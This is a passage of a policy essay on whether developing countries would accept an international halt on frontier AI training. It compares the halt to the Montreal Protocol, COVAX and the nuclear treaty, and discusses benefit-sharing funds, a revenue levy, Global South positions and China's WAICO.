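2. A Multilateral Fund pays developing countries' "agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra cost of switching. If converting a factory cost $2 million and the new process saved $500,000, for example, the fund might pay $1.5 million.
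3. Rich countries owe contributions according to the scale that the UN uses for its own budget.
4. The fund's executive committee has seven members from developing countries and seven from the rest. If they cannot reach consensus, a decision needs a two-thirds majority that includes most members of each group. When all 14 vote, that means at least ten votes, with at least four from each side.
5. A developing country that cannot comply because the promised money or technology has not arrived can notify the other members. They must then decide what to do, and cannot start proceedings against it before they have met.

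The protocol also restricts trade in the chemicals with non-parties, so countries had reasons to join besides the money. But China and India stayed out at first and pressed for financial help. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after governments agreed to create the fund.

The fund's budgets for 1991 to 2026 add up to more than $5 billion. The last three years account for $965 million, or about $320 million a year, which is roughly three times the target of the nuclear agency's fund. Every UN member state has ratified the protocol, and countries have phased out about 99% of the ozone-depleting chemicals it controls. In 2022 a UN-backed scientific panel projected that the ozone layer would recover by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over the Antarctic.

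There has been some cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the discovery. Monitoring stations detected the rise by sampling the air, without any factory inspections, but a secret training run would give off no similar signal.

The protocol was also easier to achieve than a halt would be. A small number of companies made most of the chemicals, and some of the largest expected to profit from selling replacements. A refrigerator without CFCs keeps food just as cold. The protocol is therefore good evidence that fair terms can bring poorer countries into an agreement, but weak evidence that those countries would give up something that has no good replacement.

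### Sharing when supplies are short

COVAX shows what can happen to pooled access when every country wants the same product at once. The World Health Organization and two vaccine organisations, Gavi and CEPI, set it up in 2020 to buy Covid vaccines for rich and poor countries together. It aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021.

Rich countries also signed their own contracts with manufacturers and reserved much of the early supply. COVAX relied heavily on a manufacturer in India, and India restricted exports in spring 2021 when its own outbreak became severe. By the end of that year COVAX had delivered a little over 900 million doses, less than half its target. It had delivered nearly two billion when it closed at the end of 2023. Those doses saved many lives, but most countries needed them earlier.

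AI chips could become scarce in the same way if the council in MIRI's draft limited world production. COVAX's experience suggests that a promise to share chips would be worth little unless the agency already held a reserve or had priority over the producing countries' own orders.

### What separates these cases

The agreements differ most in four respects.

| | Nuclear treaty | Montreal Protocol | COVAX |
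|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a substitute for what countries give up or lack? | American protection for allies, but often nothing for others | Yes, other chemicals | No |
| Must rich countries pay? | No, the fund is voluntary | Yes, though nobody can force them | No |
| Do recipients vote? | In the IAEA, but not on most supplier controls | Yes, with half the committee's seats | They had little say over supply |
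| What do powerful countries give up? | They promise to negotiate on disarmament | They stopped using the chemicals first | Very little, since they kept their own contracts |

On the IAEA's board, 13 seats go to countries with advanced nuclear technology, and the agency's members elect the other 22, taking regional balance into account. Developing countries therefore have real influence over the agency, but they have much less over the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which decides whether many of them can buy the equipment they want.

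The Chemical Weapons Convention supports the case for holding powerful countries to the same rule as everyone else. It bans chemical weapons for all 193 members, including the United States and Russia, and its inspectors have overseen the destruction of every declared stockpile. Members also receive support for peaceful chemistry. Syria used chemical weapons after it joined, so equal rules still need enforcement.

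Making payment compulsory would not ensure that it arrives on time. Contributions to the IAEA's regular budget, which pays for inspections, are compulsory, but APLN reports that the United States and China, which together owe 45% of that budget, have increasingly paid late. If the same two countries led a halt, funding for its inspectors could also arrive late.

A few cases cannot prove that these conditions make a bargain last. The nuclear treaty does poorly on most of them, yet it has survived for more than half a century. The conditions seem to explain its members' unhappiness better than its survival. That matters for a halt because unhappy members may be less willing to accept new restrictions, or to stay when leaving becomes attractive.

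### Where the nuclear analogy fails

Belfield finds the comparison appealing because frontier training, like nuclear energy, depends on scarce equipment that inspectors can count. But even if inspectors could count all of it, peaceful and dangerous uses would be harder to separate for AI than for nuclear energy.

Most power reactors use uranium in which 3% to 5% of the atoms are the type that splits easily, while a bomb usually needs about 90%. Inspectors can measure the difference, and a country can run a power station for decades without having the material for a weapon. It can also import the fuel and return it after use.

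The separation is imperfect because the same centrifuges can produce both grades, and enriching uranium to 5% takes well over half the work of enriching it to 90%. That is why enrichment has caused much of the dispute with Iran, and why supplier countries worry when Non-Aligned states insist on a right to the full fuel cycle.

A useful general-purpose AI model is more like an enrichment plant than a reactor. Its useful and dangerous abilities are often the same, and no measurement of a model is equivalent to uranium's enrichment percentage. Training compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Reactor fuel also runs out, so a supplier can stop sending it to a country that breaks the rules, but a copy of a model's weights doesn't run out.

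Countries that renounced the bomb gave up nothing they needed for hospitals or power stations, so a fair nuclear bargain could offer them nearly all the civilian benefits of the technology. An AI halt would have to withhold some civilian benefits from everyone, because the more capable models it prevented might have been extremely valuable in peaceful work. Existing models and specialised systems would replace some of that value, but nobody knows how much.

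A halt would be fairer than the nuclear treaty in one important respect. The treaty allowed five countries to keep their weapons, and the world's stockpile kept growing for about 16 years after it took effect. Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China would have to stop training larger models when everyone else did, and inspectors would visit their data centres too. The two countries would still keep their existing models and their vetoes. The nearest nuclear equivalent would have been a 1970 treaty that froze every arsenal at its existing size and opened them all to inspection. Non-nuclear states would still have been unequal, but they would not have had to wait for the arms race to stop.

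## What could a development fund share under a halt?

The Montreal Protocol's fund had the clear job of paying for the switch to other chemicals, but an AI development fund would first have to decide what to share. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) sort the possibilities into three groups: the resources developers use to build AI, access to finished systems, and money. They wrote for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, and did not have a halt in mind. A halt would make chips harder to share, existing models easier to share, and future profits a much less reliable source of money.

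| What the fund shares | How | Need it meets | What a country must already have | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, data, skills and know-how | Shared computing centres, cloud credits, training courses, open datasets | AI built for local languages and problems | Steady electricity, engineers, local data | Someone trains a dangerous model |
| Access to finished systems | Subsidies, lower prices in poorer countries, public weights | Better services without the cost of developing a model | Internet, suitable devices, digital skills | Misuse, and dependence on the supplier |
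| Money | Company donations, taxes, a global fund, dividends from AI shares | Whatever the recipient thinks most urgent | A trustworthy way to pay people or public services | Political interference, and donors who stop paying |

### Electricity and internet access

About a third of the world's people have no reliable internet connection. In sub-Saharan Africa, only 37% were online in 2023, and a study of the region found that 47% of city residents had access, compared with 12% of rural residents. Many places also lack steady electricity. A free chatbot would therefore mostly reach people in cities, who tend to be better off.

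For this reason, Dennis and colleagues would start by funding digital infrastructure, which carries little risk and is useful even to people who never use AI. A halt would also affect this form of help least, because phone masts and power lines contain no AI chips.

Skilled workers are harder to keep in a country than cables. In 2022, reportedly only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India stayed there. If a fund paid for training but local employers had no jobs to offer, foreign companies would get much of the benefit.

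### Chips, data and know-how

Chips are the most awkward thing to share under a halt. Ignoring the cost of buildings and electricity, a fund with $1.35 billion could buy 45,000 H100s at $30,000 each, or about 350 for each of the world's roughly 130 low- and middle-income countries. At the speed MIRI assumes, 350 chips would reach the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about 33 days. Inspectors would have up to 130 more sites to watch, and the draft forbids members from spreading their chips over too many places to monitor feasibly.

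A shared computing centre would avoid most of this. Dennis and colleagues compare the idea to CERN, the European physics laboratory, where many states pool their resources. Researchers could use the centre over the internet, and inspectors would have one site to monitor. A halt might make the chips easier to find, since those now used to train frontier models would be available for other uses. But whoever ran the centre could cut off a user at once, so a country would gain less independence than from owning chips.

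Data and skills are much easier to reconcile with a halt. Under MIRI's draft, anyone may adapt an existing model without approval if the work takes less than 10^22 FLOP. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token, which is a word or part of a word. A model with 70 billion weights could therefore be trained on about 24 billion tokens within that limit. Dennis and colleagues equate 15 trillion tokens with 128 million books, so 24 billion tokens is about 200,000 books, more digitised text than many languages have.

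A team in Addis Ababa could therefore adapt a public model to Amharic without asking permission. It might get help from projects like Aya, in which the Canadian company Cohere collected training data in dozens of underrepresented languages. The team could not legally build a rival to the best existing models, but many local uses would not require one.

The GovAI list also includes information about how developers train their models. The research ban in MIRI's draft would limit what a fund could share, because it prohibits members from teaching or publishing banned methods. A fund could teach the methods on the approved list, but not a new method that greatly reduced the compute needed for training, which is what a country with few chips would most like to learn.

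### Access to existing models

Sharing access to an approved model doesn't conflict with a limit on training or chips. The weights can stay in a monitored data centre while people elsewhere use the model through an app or an API (a connection that lets other software send requests to the model).

Price is the obvious obstacle. In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, which was at least 20% of average income in low-income countries. Companies could charge less in poorer countries, as Netflix and Microsoft do, although customers elsewhere might disguise their location to get the discount. Governments could also finance purchases, as America's Export-Import Bank already does, but the bank authorised only about $8 million for foreign buyers of American AI between January 2020 and September 2023.

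Dennis and colleagues concede that much of AI's benefit may spread through the market without a fund. Prices have fallen quickly, and people in more than 150 countries have downloaded Meta's Llama models hundreds of millions of times. A halt would weaken this argument. People could keep the public models they already had, but developers could not release new ones trained above the limit. The best closed models would face no new rivals of that size, so their owners might have less reason to lower prices.

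On the other hand, a shared model would keep its value for longer under a halt, because the best existing model might remain the best for years. Without a halt, a donor could keep recipients permanently a generation behind by sharing last year's system. The longer-lasting value would make access more useful to the recipient, but might also make the owner less willing to share the model.

### Where the money would come from

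Cash is the most flexible benefit because a government can spend it on vaccines or roads as well as on AI. In a summary that shares the GovAI report's title, Clare, Manning and Dennis add that cash may do little for countries that want to take part in developing AI.

The best-known way to raise the money is the Windfall Clause. AI companies would promise to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold, such as a sizeable fraction of the world's economic output. They would sign before they had made those profits, when the promise would cost them little.

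If the threshold were 1% of world output, or somewhat over $1 trillion a year, the clause would pay nothing today. The combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, before costs, is little more than a tenth of that. A halt would make a windfall even less likely, because profits on that scale presumably require AI much more capable than today's.

Such promises may also fail once large sums are at stake. OpenAI originally capped its investors' returns and said anything above the cap would go to its non-profit parent. Dennis and colleagues cite reports that OpenAI planned to drop the cap to attract investors, and the company dropped it in October 2025.

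Another proposal is a multilateral version of the AI Growth Bond, in which a public body would buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends internationally. The shares' value would rise with the industry's, so the scheme would pay most when AI was causing the most economic disruption, which makes it sensible insurance against that disruption. It would be poor insurance against a halt, because if AI companies stopped growing, the dividends would shrink just when poorer countries wanted compensation for the growth they had lost.

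AI companies would still have some income during a halt, because they could keep selling their existing models. They would also no longer have to pay for ever larger training runs, and they would be protected from new competitors. A levy on current revenue would therefore be a better source of money during a halt than a promise about future profits. The levy is also arguably fair, since the companies would owe part of their protected position to the treaty.

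### What a 1% levy would raise

OpenAI's annual recurring revenue is nearly $70 billion, according to unnamed sources cited in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Axios, September 2026). Anthropic's annual revenue run rate was more than $65 billion at the end of July, according to *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (Reuters, August 2026). A 1% levy on their combined revenue of about $135 billion would raise about $1.35 billion a year.

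About 6.7 billion people live in low- and middle-income countries, which still include China. Each person's share would be 20 US cents a year, or about 25 cents if China were excluded. If the fund helped only the nearly 700 million people in extreme poverty, each would get about $1.90.

These inputs are rough. Neither revenue figure is audited, they come from different dates, and a run rate only projects recent sales over a whole year. Nobody knows how a halt would change these revenues. Dennis and colleagues suggest that chipmakers such as Nvidia could contribute too. That would raise more today, but chip sales are among the things a halt would restrict most.

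Still, $1.35 billion is about four times the yearly budget of the Montreal Protocol's fund, and it could pay for many phone masts or language datasets. But it would cover only 5.6 million chatbot subscriptions at $240 a year, fewer than one for every thousand people in these countries.

It also could not make up for a serious loss of economic growth. The prices and income shares that Dennis and colleagues report imply an annual output of about $1,270 per person in Ethiopia. If a halt made Ethiopians 1% poorer than they would otherwise have been, compensating all of the roughly 130 million people there would cost about $1.7 billion a year, more than the whole levy. The true loss could be much smaller, or much larger if Barnett's economic models are right. A levy large enough to cover even modest losses across all these countries would take most of the two companies' revenue.

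In February 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global fund to build AI capacity in developing countries, with a target of $3 billion. The levy would raise that much in a little over two years, whereas the UN's plan relies on voluntary contributions.

Earlier pledges for AI capacity were far smaller. Dennis and colleagues describe two: $100 million through an American-led partnership, and about the same amount for Africa from Britain, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and African partners. Neither was made to the UN fund. Each equals about 27 days of revenue from the levy.

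### Why donors and recipients want different things

People support benefit-sharing for three main reasons, according to Dennis and colleagues. Some want faster growth and better public services in poorer countries. Others want those countries to be able to develop and regulate AI for themselves, which the GovAI report calls technological self-determination. Governments that lead in AI may support benefit-sharing to gain allies, customers or backing for their preferred rules.

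These aims often conflict. A cheap American model might raise incomes and increase American influence, but leave the recipient more dependent on an American company. The supplier could add conditions, such as a ban on developing competing models. Under the Kyoto climate treaty, many projects to transfer green technology came with intellectual-property terms that made it hard for recipients to adapt the technology to local needs.

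A fund attached to a halt would exist partly to win support for it, so donors would want to stop helping a country that broke the rules. Countries that want self-determination would prefer help that donors cannot use as leverage. A reasonable compromise would make access to chips and powerful models depend on compliance, while aid for electricity, internet access and schools would continue regardless. Donors would lose some leverage, but cutting off that aid would do little to prevent superintelligence.

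Dennis and colleagues also warn that powerful states could restrict a technology that would otherwise have spread, then offer to ease the restriction in return for agreement. MIRI's offer of AI chips to members follows this pattern, although MIRI has a safety reason for the restriction.

### Payment for joining, or a right to share

Who can claim the money depends on whether it is a payment for joining or something people have a right to. If it is a payment, a country that stays out gets nothing, and donors can stop once they no longer need a member's cooperation. If people have a right to share in the technology, those in countries that stay out have a claim too, and a donor who stops paying is withholding money it owes.

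In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue that everyone is morally entitled to benefit materially from advanced technology, including people who did nothing to create it. One of their five arguments draws on Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which includes a right to "share in scientific advancement and its benefits".

Two inventions illustrate what is at stake. A family of London barber-surgeons developed obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and kept them secret for more than three generations, while women and babies died in difficult births elsewhere. Volvo let every carmaker use its 1959 three-point seat belt design without royalties, and the design has since saved hundreds of thousands of lives in the United States alone.

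Gabriel and Kasirzadeh acknowledge weaknesses in the human-rights argument. It is strongest for people whose basic needs are unmet and weakens once those needs are met. It is not obvious whether governments or companies have to pay. AI may not yet be necessary to meet most of these needs, though they think this could change. They treat a say in governing the technology as a separate matter, so a right to benefit would not give anyone a vote on the training limit.

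Their argument counts against a halt in which the owners of existing models keep all the gains. It doesn't clearly count against halting itself, because a claim to share in what people have invented isn't obviously a claim that they must invent more.

A moral right alone would not stop a donor from withdrawing money. Dennis and colleagues point out that a country that had planned around the help could then end up more vulnerable than before. A halt adds to the problem because the recipient would already have given up the option of training large models. To leave MIRI's agreement, it would have to give a year's notice and surrender its large chip clusters, whereas a donor could miss a payment at any time.

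Donors could make the promise more credible by paying in advance. A fund that spent 4% of its capital each year would need about $34 billion to pay out $1.35 billion a year indefinitely. That $34 billion is a quarter of the two companies' combined annual revenue, so they would probably fight it, but governments could build up the capital over several years. The donors would also have to keep the money where none of them could easily freeze it.

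The treaty could also penalise missed payments. Releasing the unpaid country from the training limit would be fair but dangerous, since that country might then build the kind of AI the halt was meant to prevent. A safer penalty would limit the number of new chips the donor could buy until it paid.

### What halt proposals actually promise

MIRI's draft contains almost none of this. Its preamble, which Scher and colleagues modelled on that of the nuclear treaty, mentions preserving access to AI's benefits. But Articles I to XIV include no development fund and no counterpart to the nuclear treaty's duty to help with peaceful uses.

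The commentary does discuss paying people whose cooperation the halt would need. Scher and colleagues mention compensation for owners if the American government seizes their chips, and financial rewards for whistleblowers. They also suggest incentives for researchers who lose their jobs, citing a centre founded in 1994 that kept former Soviet nuclear scientists employed on peaceful work. These are sensible precautions, but they reward people who could otherwise undermine the halt. A country with no chips and few AI researchers has little to offer or threaten with, so it would do badly under a system that pays for cooperation.

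The *Statement on Superintelligence* of 2025 doesn't mention a fund either. MAGIC promises its members a share of the benefits, but it is not a full halt.

Adding a fund to MIRI's draft would require few new procedures. The council already sets each member's contribution to the agency's regular budget, and could use the same scale for development money. But the United States and China, which would be paying for the fund, would have to agree to the amendment.

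## Do governments and scholars from the Global South accept the offer?

Governments in the Global South, a loose name for the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America, have mostly not answered the offer. In their main joint statements of 2026, they asked for access to AI, help building their own capacity and a say in the rules, but not for a halt. The statements are indirect evidence of whether these governments would accept a training limit in return. A few commentators have discussed a halt or slowdown directly, and they disagree.

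### What governments asked for

The AI Impact Summit in New Delhi ended in February 2026 with a declaration that 86 countries and two international organisations endorsed, according to Business Today's *86 countries back India AI Impact Summit declaration* (2026). NewsX's *What is Delhi AI Declaration* (2026) lists the United States, Russia and China among them. A text that all three could support was unlikely to include a halt. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (2026) describes the declaration's principles as voluntary. The endorsers want all countries to be able to "develop, adopt and deploy AI". A halt with shared access would help countries adopt and deploy AI but limit what they could develop.

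In July, 163 countries sent delegations to the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. Speaking there for the Group of 77 and China (2026), Uruguay called AI "first and foremost, a development issue". It asked for technology transfer, stronger institutions and voluntary financing, but did not mention a halt.

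The group did say that AI governance cannot succeed if only the most technologically capable countries shape it. It also expects the next divide to be about "access to the capacity to shape technology", which means more than access to finished products. Both points count against a halt run by the United States and China, even one that came with generous access. (China joined in this statement, although MIRI's draft would give it one of the two vetoes.)

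The South Centre, a policy research organisation of developing countries, demanded an equal voice for the Global South and compulsory technology transfer in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). It added that access to AI without the capability to use it is not inclusion. A halt could satisfy much of this, but MIRI's research ban would prevent the transfer of new methods for training models cheaply.

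The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* summarises four areas where the Dialogue's co-chairs, El Salvador and Estonia, saw emerging agreement: AI's promise for development, the gaps between countries, human rights, and the need for cooperation. A halt is not among them, but that is weak evidence that countries oppose one, since a summary of common ground would leave out anything that even a few large countries disliked.

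Governments may also have different priorities from other people in their countries. The ITU (2026), the UN's telecommunications agency, reported that the Dialogue had received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first.

The African Union has no known position on a halt. Its main AI policy, the 2024 Continental AI Strategy, deals with development and capacity. Research ICT Africa's *Understanding the AI Governance Dialogue and what it means for Africans* (2026) warns that, without a binding common framework, African states will keep negotiating individually with the dominant blocs. Advocates of a halt might therefore have to persuade African governments one at a time, and a large power could offer each a separate deal to stay out of the halt.

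The BRICS summit in New Delhi in September was a better test, because Amodei published his call for a slowdown at almost the same time. The group's 11 members include Brazil, India, China, South Africa, Ethiopia and Indonesia. In their declaration, they called AI an "immense opportunity" and asked for wider access along with safety, according to The Irish Times' *West fears AI may kill us all* (2026). Amodei had given them reason to be suspicious, since he wanted any slowdown to protect the lead of the United States and its allies.

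South Africa's president, Cyril Ramaphosa, supported Amodei's call for outside checks and government oversight of AI companies. He also proposed that BRICS set up an international mechanism for independent scientific evaluation of AI, according to ITWeb's *Balancing the AI revolution* (2026). A country could want this kind of scrutiny whether or not AI development is halted.

Later that month, Altman and Amodei addressed the UN Security Council. At the same session, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Therese Kayikwamba Wagner, said developing countries should not become "mere users" of technology designed elsewhere. The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026) reports that 128 delegations raised AI in that year's UN debate, up from five in 2022. Many asked who would bear the risks as well as who would benefit.

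### China's rival offer

China offers access to AI without a halt in its development. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), and eight more joined soon after. The members include Brazil, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Kenya, Pakistan and South Africa, but not India. A Chinese research centre estimates that the members have nearly half the world's population, though the figure is probably closer to 40%.

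According to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), WAICO has a council that makes decisions and a secretariat that carries them out. WAICO's priorities are to build capacity, match countries' needs with suppliers and support the UN's work on AI. China has also offered 5,000 training places to developing countries, according to CISS's *From Shanghai to the World* (2026). At the BRICS summit, President Xi Jinping promised to help build an open-source AI community and smart factories.

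| | WAICO | A halt with an agency and a fund |
|---|---|---|
| Status | 37 members | A proposal |
| Limit on training | None among its stated priorities | Yes |
| Benefits | Training, joint research, open-source projects, help for industry | Shared models, inspected chips, money |
| Leading power | China | The United States and China |
| What a member risks | Dependence on Chinese technology and standards | Dependence on existing models, and penalties for breaking the limit |

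A country could join WAICO and also accept a halt. But a government that can already get models and training from China has less reason to accept a limit in exchange for them. China Policy's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* (2026) describes the organisation as part of a Chinese alternative to an American approach based on export controls. Every new American restriction makes that alternative more attractive.

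If China agreed to a halt, Chinese companies could no longer release new open models above the limit, so WAICO would have less to offer. WAICO could still distribute existing models and train engineers, and it might even do some of the new agency's work. But China would lose a useful way to win other countries' support, which is one more reason it might refuse.

China's offer may not give members much independence either. SESEC points out that most members have limited technical ability, and leaves open whether they will simply adopt Chinese standards.

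### What scholars and campaigners say

The most direct academic criticism of benefit-sharing comes from Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*. They argue that it will probably strengthen the countries that already lead in AI, because those countries decide what to share and with whom. They also object to the term itself, writing that "sharing" may reflect a relationship of dependence and that "benefits" seems to deny that the profits are rooted in extraction.

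Their evidence comes from earlier promises to share benefits. Under several international agreements, countries supply genetic material for medical research and should receive benefits in return, but they usually do not get the resulting products, such as those used in pandemics. The UN also declared that space exploration should benefit all humankind, yet poorer countries still depend on the major space powers. These cases show that such promises often achieve little, though Wiaterek and Snoeij do not compare them with successes such as the Montreal Protocol.

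They want poorer countries to use whatever bargaining power they have. India, for example, was OpenAI's second-largest market when they wrote, so it might be able to demand access to the best models and the means to develop such models at home. Under a halt, India would keep its bargaining power as a customer but could no longer demand the means to develop those models.

Wiaterek and Snoeij do not discuss a halt, and they wrote seven months before MIRI's draft appeared, so their view of the offer has to be inferred. They would probably accept an agency that gave poorer countries real control and reject one that relied on American and Chinese goodwill.

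Chinasa Okolo and Jake Effoduh, two scholars who have written extensively about AI in Africa, helped write the GovAI report. The report treats benefit-sharing as worthwhile but risky, so its answer is conditional, though nobody can tell which parts Okolo or Effoduh wrote. Dennis and colleagues expect recipients to doubt rich countries' promises. In 2023, only five of 31 rich donor countries exceeded the UN's foreign aid target of 0.7% of national income.

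They also identify a tension that better verification would not remove. If shared chips come with monitoring devices, a country has to accept outside control to get something meant to make it more independent. The report cites Marie-Therese Png's 2022 work on how inequalities of power shape negotiations over AI governance. That work also predates MIRI's draft, so it is not a response to it.

Two coalitions of civil-society groups, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, have asked for a different kind of moratorium. They want to stop the sale and use of systems that seriously threaten human rights, such as remote biometric recognition, social scoring, spyware and AI-driven autonomous weapons. They made this demand in a joint statement issued before the Geneva meeting and published by CIPESA (2026), an African digital-policy organisation.

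The coalitions also want AI developers to follow the precautionary principle, under which serious potential harm justifies restraint before anyone has proved that it will happen. Advocates of a halt reason similarly, but the coalitions apply the principle to harms to rights, democracy and the environment, and do not ask for a limit on training.

### Supporters and opponents of a pause

The Indian columnist Mithun MK (2026), in *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not*, supports a temporary, verifiable pause. He is sceptical of forecasts of human extinction, but thinks governments should respond to AI systems that have already broken into outside organisations. Under his plan, evaluators would work inside the leading companies, and governments would agree on capability levels that would trigger more tests or a temporary halt.

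MK supports a pause only if American and Chinese companies cannot use it to preserve their lead. He wants India to argue that countries without frontier laboratories deserve a say before they absorb the disruption. He shares the exclusion objection but draws the opposite conclusion, that India's lack of influence is a reason to help design a pause.

By contrast, *The AI Revolution*, an opinion article from another Indian outlet, NDTV, says it is unrealistic to ask the world to stop, because countries that slowed down could fall behind militarily. It does accept that AI needs international safeguards. MIRI's draft tries to solve the military problem by binding rival countries to the same agreement. The article does not discuss verification, so it is unclear whether reliable inspections would change the writer's mind.

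These two writers disagree, which shows that critics from the Global South do not share a single view. Neither represents India, and neither has considered the full exchange of a training limit for access and money. Whether governments and scholars would accept that exchange is still an open question. It helps to ask which objections would remain if the agency shared models reliably and the fund paid on time.

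### The danger to countries that had no say

Advocates mainly reply that an uncontrolled superintelligence would harm countries that had no part in building it, an argument that does not depend on the agency or the fund. Scher and colleagues think it could kill everyone, either deliberately, to stop people from building a rival AI, or as a side effect of pursuing its own goals. If they are right, people in Malawi have as much reason to want a halt as people in California.

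Poorer countries might even have more reason to worry about lesser disasters. Dennis and colleagues note that a biological weapon made with AI's help could do more damage where health services have fewer resources. Tombe (2026) likewise argues in *Priorities for Africa* that Africa is more exposed to AI's harms and has less influence over the technology.

This is a good argument for a halt, but it doesn't justify letting two countries run one, because if everyone bears the risk, everyone has a claim to help decide how much risk is acceptable.

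The civil-society coalitions want to apply "common but differentiated responsibilities" to AI. Under this principle from environmental diplomacy, all countries share a problem, but those that did most to cause it should do most to solve it. Applied to a halt, the principle would support the Montreal Protocol's approach, in which rich countries phased out ozone-depleting chemicals first and paid for others to follow.

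Scher and colleagues say a halt could also prevent mass unemployment. Many poorer countries compete by offering cheap labour for manufacturing or office work, and Dennis and colleagues warn that automation could take away this advantage. A government that did not care about superintelligence might therefore support a halt to protect jobs.

### Who decides when the halt ends?

Under MIRI's draft, most members would have no vote on the training limit, so even a country with excellent access could not help decide when the halt should end. The 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* also makes public support a condition for lifting the ban without specifying whose support counts. Most of the world's people live in the Global South, so a world vote and an American one could easily have different results.

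Advocates can correctly reply that voting for superintelligence cannot make it safe. But safety is a matter of degree, and someone has to decide whether a 1% chance of disaster is low enough. Scientists have no special authority to decide that for everyone else.

The treaty could separate the two questions. The UN's new Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the Group of 77 has welcomed, could estimate the danger. The United States and China could then lift the limit only if a majority of members agreed. This would suit advocates because it would make the halt harder to end, although either country could still leave the treaty.

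A country that wanted the halt to end sooner would gain nothing from this. It would prefer a vote every five years on whether to continue, but advocates of the halt would object that the danger doesn't end on a fixed schedule. A bloc of countries could also threaten to let the halt lapse unless the bloc received more money. New voting rules can give countries a say, but they cannot satisfy both the countries that want the halt to end early and the countries that fear it will.

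### Dependence on foreign models

Even if the agency never cut anyone off, most countries would still rely on models that American or Chinese companies had designed. Those companies would have chosen which languages the models worked well in, which medical guidelines their answers followed and which political questions they were built not to answer.

Advocates can argue that having no halt would be worse, because the leading companies will keep releasing better models and governments that cannot build their own will rely on them more. A halt would give local developers time to adapt existing models.

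Many countries would lose little for now by giving up the right to train a frontier model. Grigorian (2026) argues in *Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* that governments with high debts have little money for expensive AI industries and could gain more by helping businesses adopt the technology. India, Brazil or a rich Gulf state would lose much more, because they might otherwise develop serious competitors.

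One remedy would be a catch-up allowance, which would let countries behind the frontier train models up to the level of the best existing ones in a supervised international centre. The civil-society coalitions already want a "CERN for AI" that would give researchers from developing countries public computing power. The allowance would also partly meet MK's condition, because the leaders would have to stop while others caught up.

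The allowance would have to limit a model's capabilities as well as its training computation, since a newer training method could produce a more capable model with the same computation. Evaluators might misjudge a model's abilities, and every new developer would be another potential source of leaks. MIRI would probably consider this too dangerous, as it wants to ban training runs far smaller than those behind today's best models. A safer version would give every member the weights of an approved existing model, but members would not learn how to build one.

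### Growth that a halt might prevent

Even a well-run fund could not replace the medical care or teaching that better AI might have provided. Sub-Saharan Africa has about three doctors per 10,000 people, compared with more than 35 in Europe. A model that could safely treat patients without a doctor would therefore be far more valuable in rural Chad than in Germany.

Estimates of AI's benefits vary widely. The Straits Times reports that the International Monetary Fund thinks AI could raise sub-Saharan Africa's output by about 4% over a decade in the right circumstances. The World Bank thinks developing countries could achieve a century's worth of development in a decade if they quickly fixed their shortages of electricity, internet connections and skills.

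If half of the IMF's 4% depended on models that a halt would prevent, the region would lose about 2% of its output by the end of the decade. That is roughly $40 billion a year at today's prices, or about 30 times what the 1% levy would raise for the whole world. Under the World Bank's forecast, the loss could be much larger.

Advocates of a halt can answer that existing models already offer much of the benefit. In 2024, the World Bank tested an AI tutor in an after-school programme in Edo State, Nigeria. Hospodářské noviny's *Zpomalit AI je neetické, ale závodit bez pravidel také*, a Czech article against slowing AI, reports that in six weeks the pupils made as much progress as others make in one and a half to two years.

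The article presents this as an example of what the poor would lose in a slowdown. But the pupils used a 2024 model, which people could go on using during a halt. Teachers also worked with them throughout, so the result does not show that AI can replace a teacher. If anything, the study suggests that poor countries could gain a great deal from existing technology that most of their schools do not use.

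Exemptions would reduce the loss further. MIRI's draft already allows them for medical technology, and the agency could prioritize diseases common in poor countries. The remaining loss would come from general-purpose models that were too dangerous to train but would have provided better medical care and teaching.

Whether that loss is worth accepting depends on how much danger the halt would avert. About 2.8 million children under five die in sub-Saharan Africa each year. Suppose better models would prevent 5% of those deaths. A ten-year halt would then lead to 1.4 million more child deaths. If it also reduced the chance of human extinction by one percentage point, it would save an average of about 82 million people now alive. Under these hypothetical assumptions, the halt would prevent more deaths than it caused if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than about 0.02 percentage points.

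That calculation favours a halt even if the danger is fairly small, but critics can reject it in two ways. They can deny that anyone can estimate such a small change in the risk of extinction, or they can point out that everyone would share the reduction in risk while children in poor countries would bear most of the harm. Better terms would not persuade someone who thinks the danger is imaginary, but they could address the second objection, for example by making rich countries pay for clinics and vaccines that save at least as many children as the halt harms.

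### Enforcement against weak states

The burden of inspections would fall mainly on the United States and China, because they have most of the world's AI computing capacity. In the Korea Times article *AI race needs a brake pedal*, Nicolas Miailhe, a co-founder of the diplomacy group AI Safety Connect, puts the American share at roughly 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at about 5%, which leaves about 5% for all other countries combined.

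Military force, by contrast, would threaten weak countries more than powerful ones. A government that found an illegal project in Texas would hesitate to bomb it, because the United States could retaliate. It would have much less to fear from bombing one in a small country with no powerful ally. This would be true even if the treaty gave every member the same rights.

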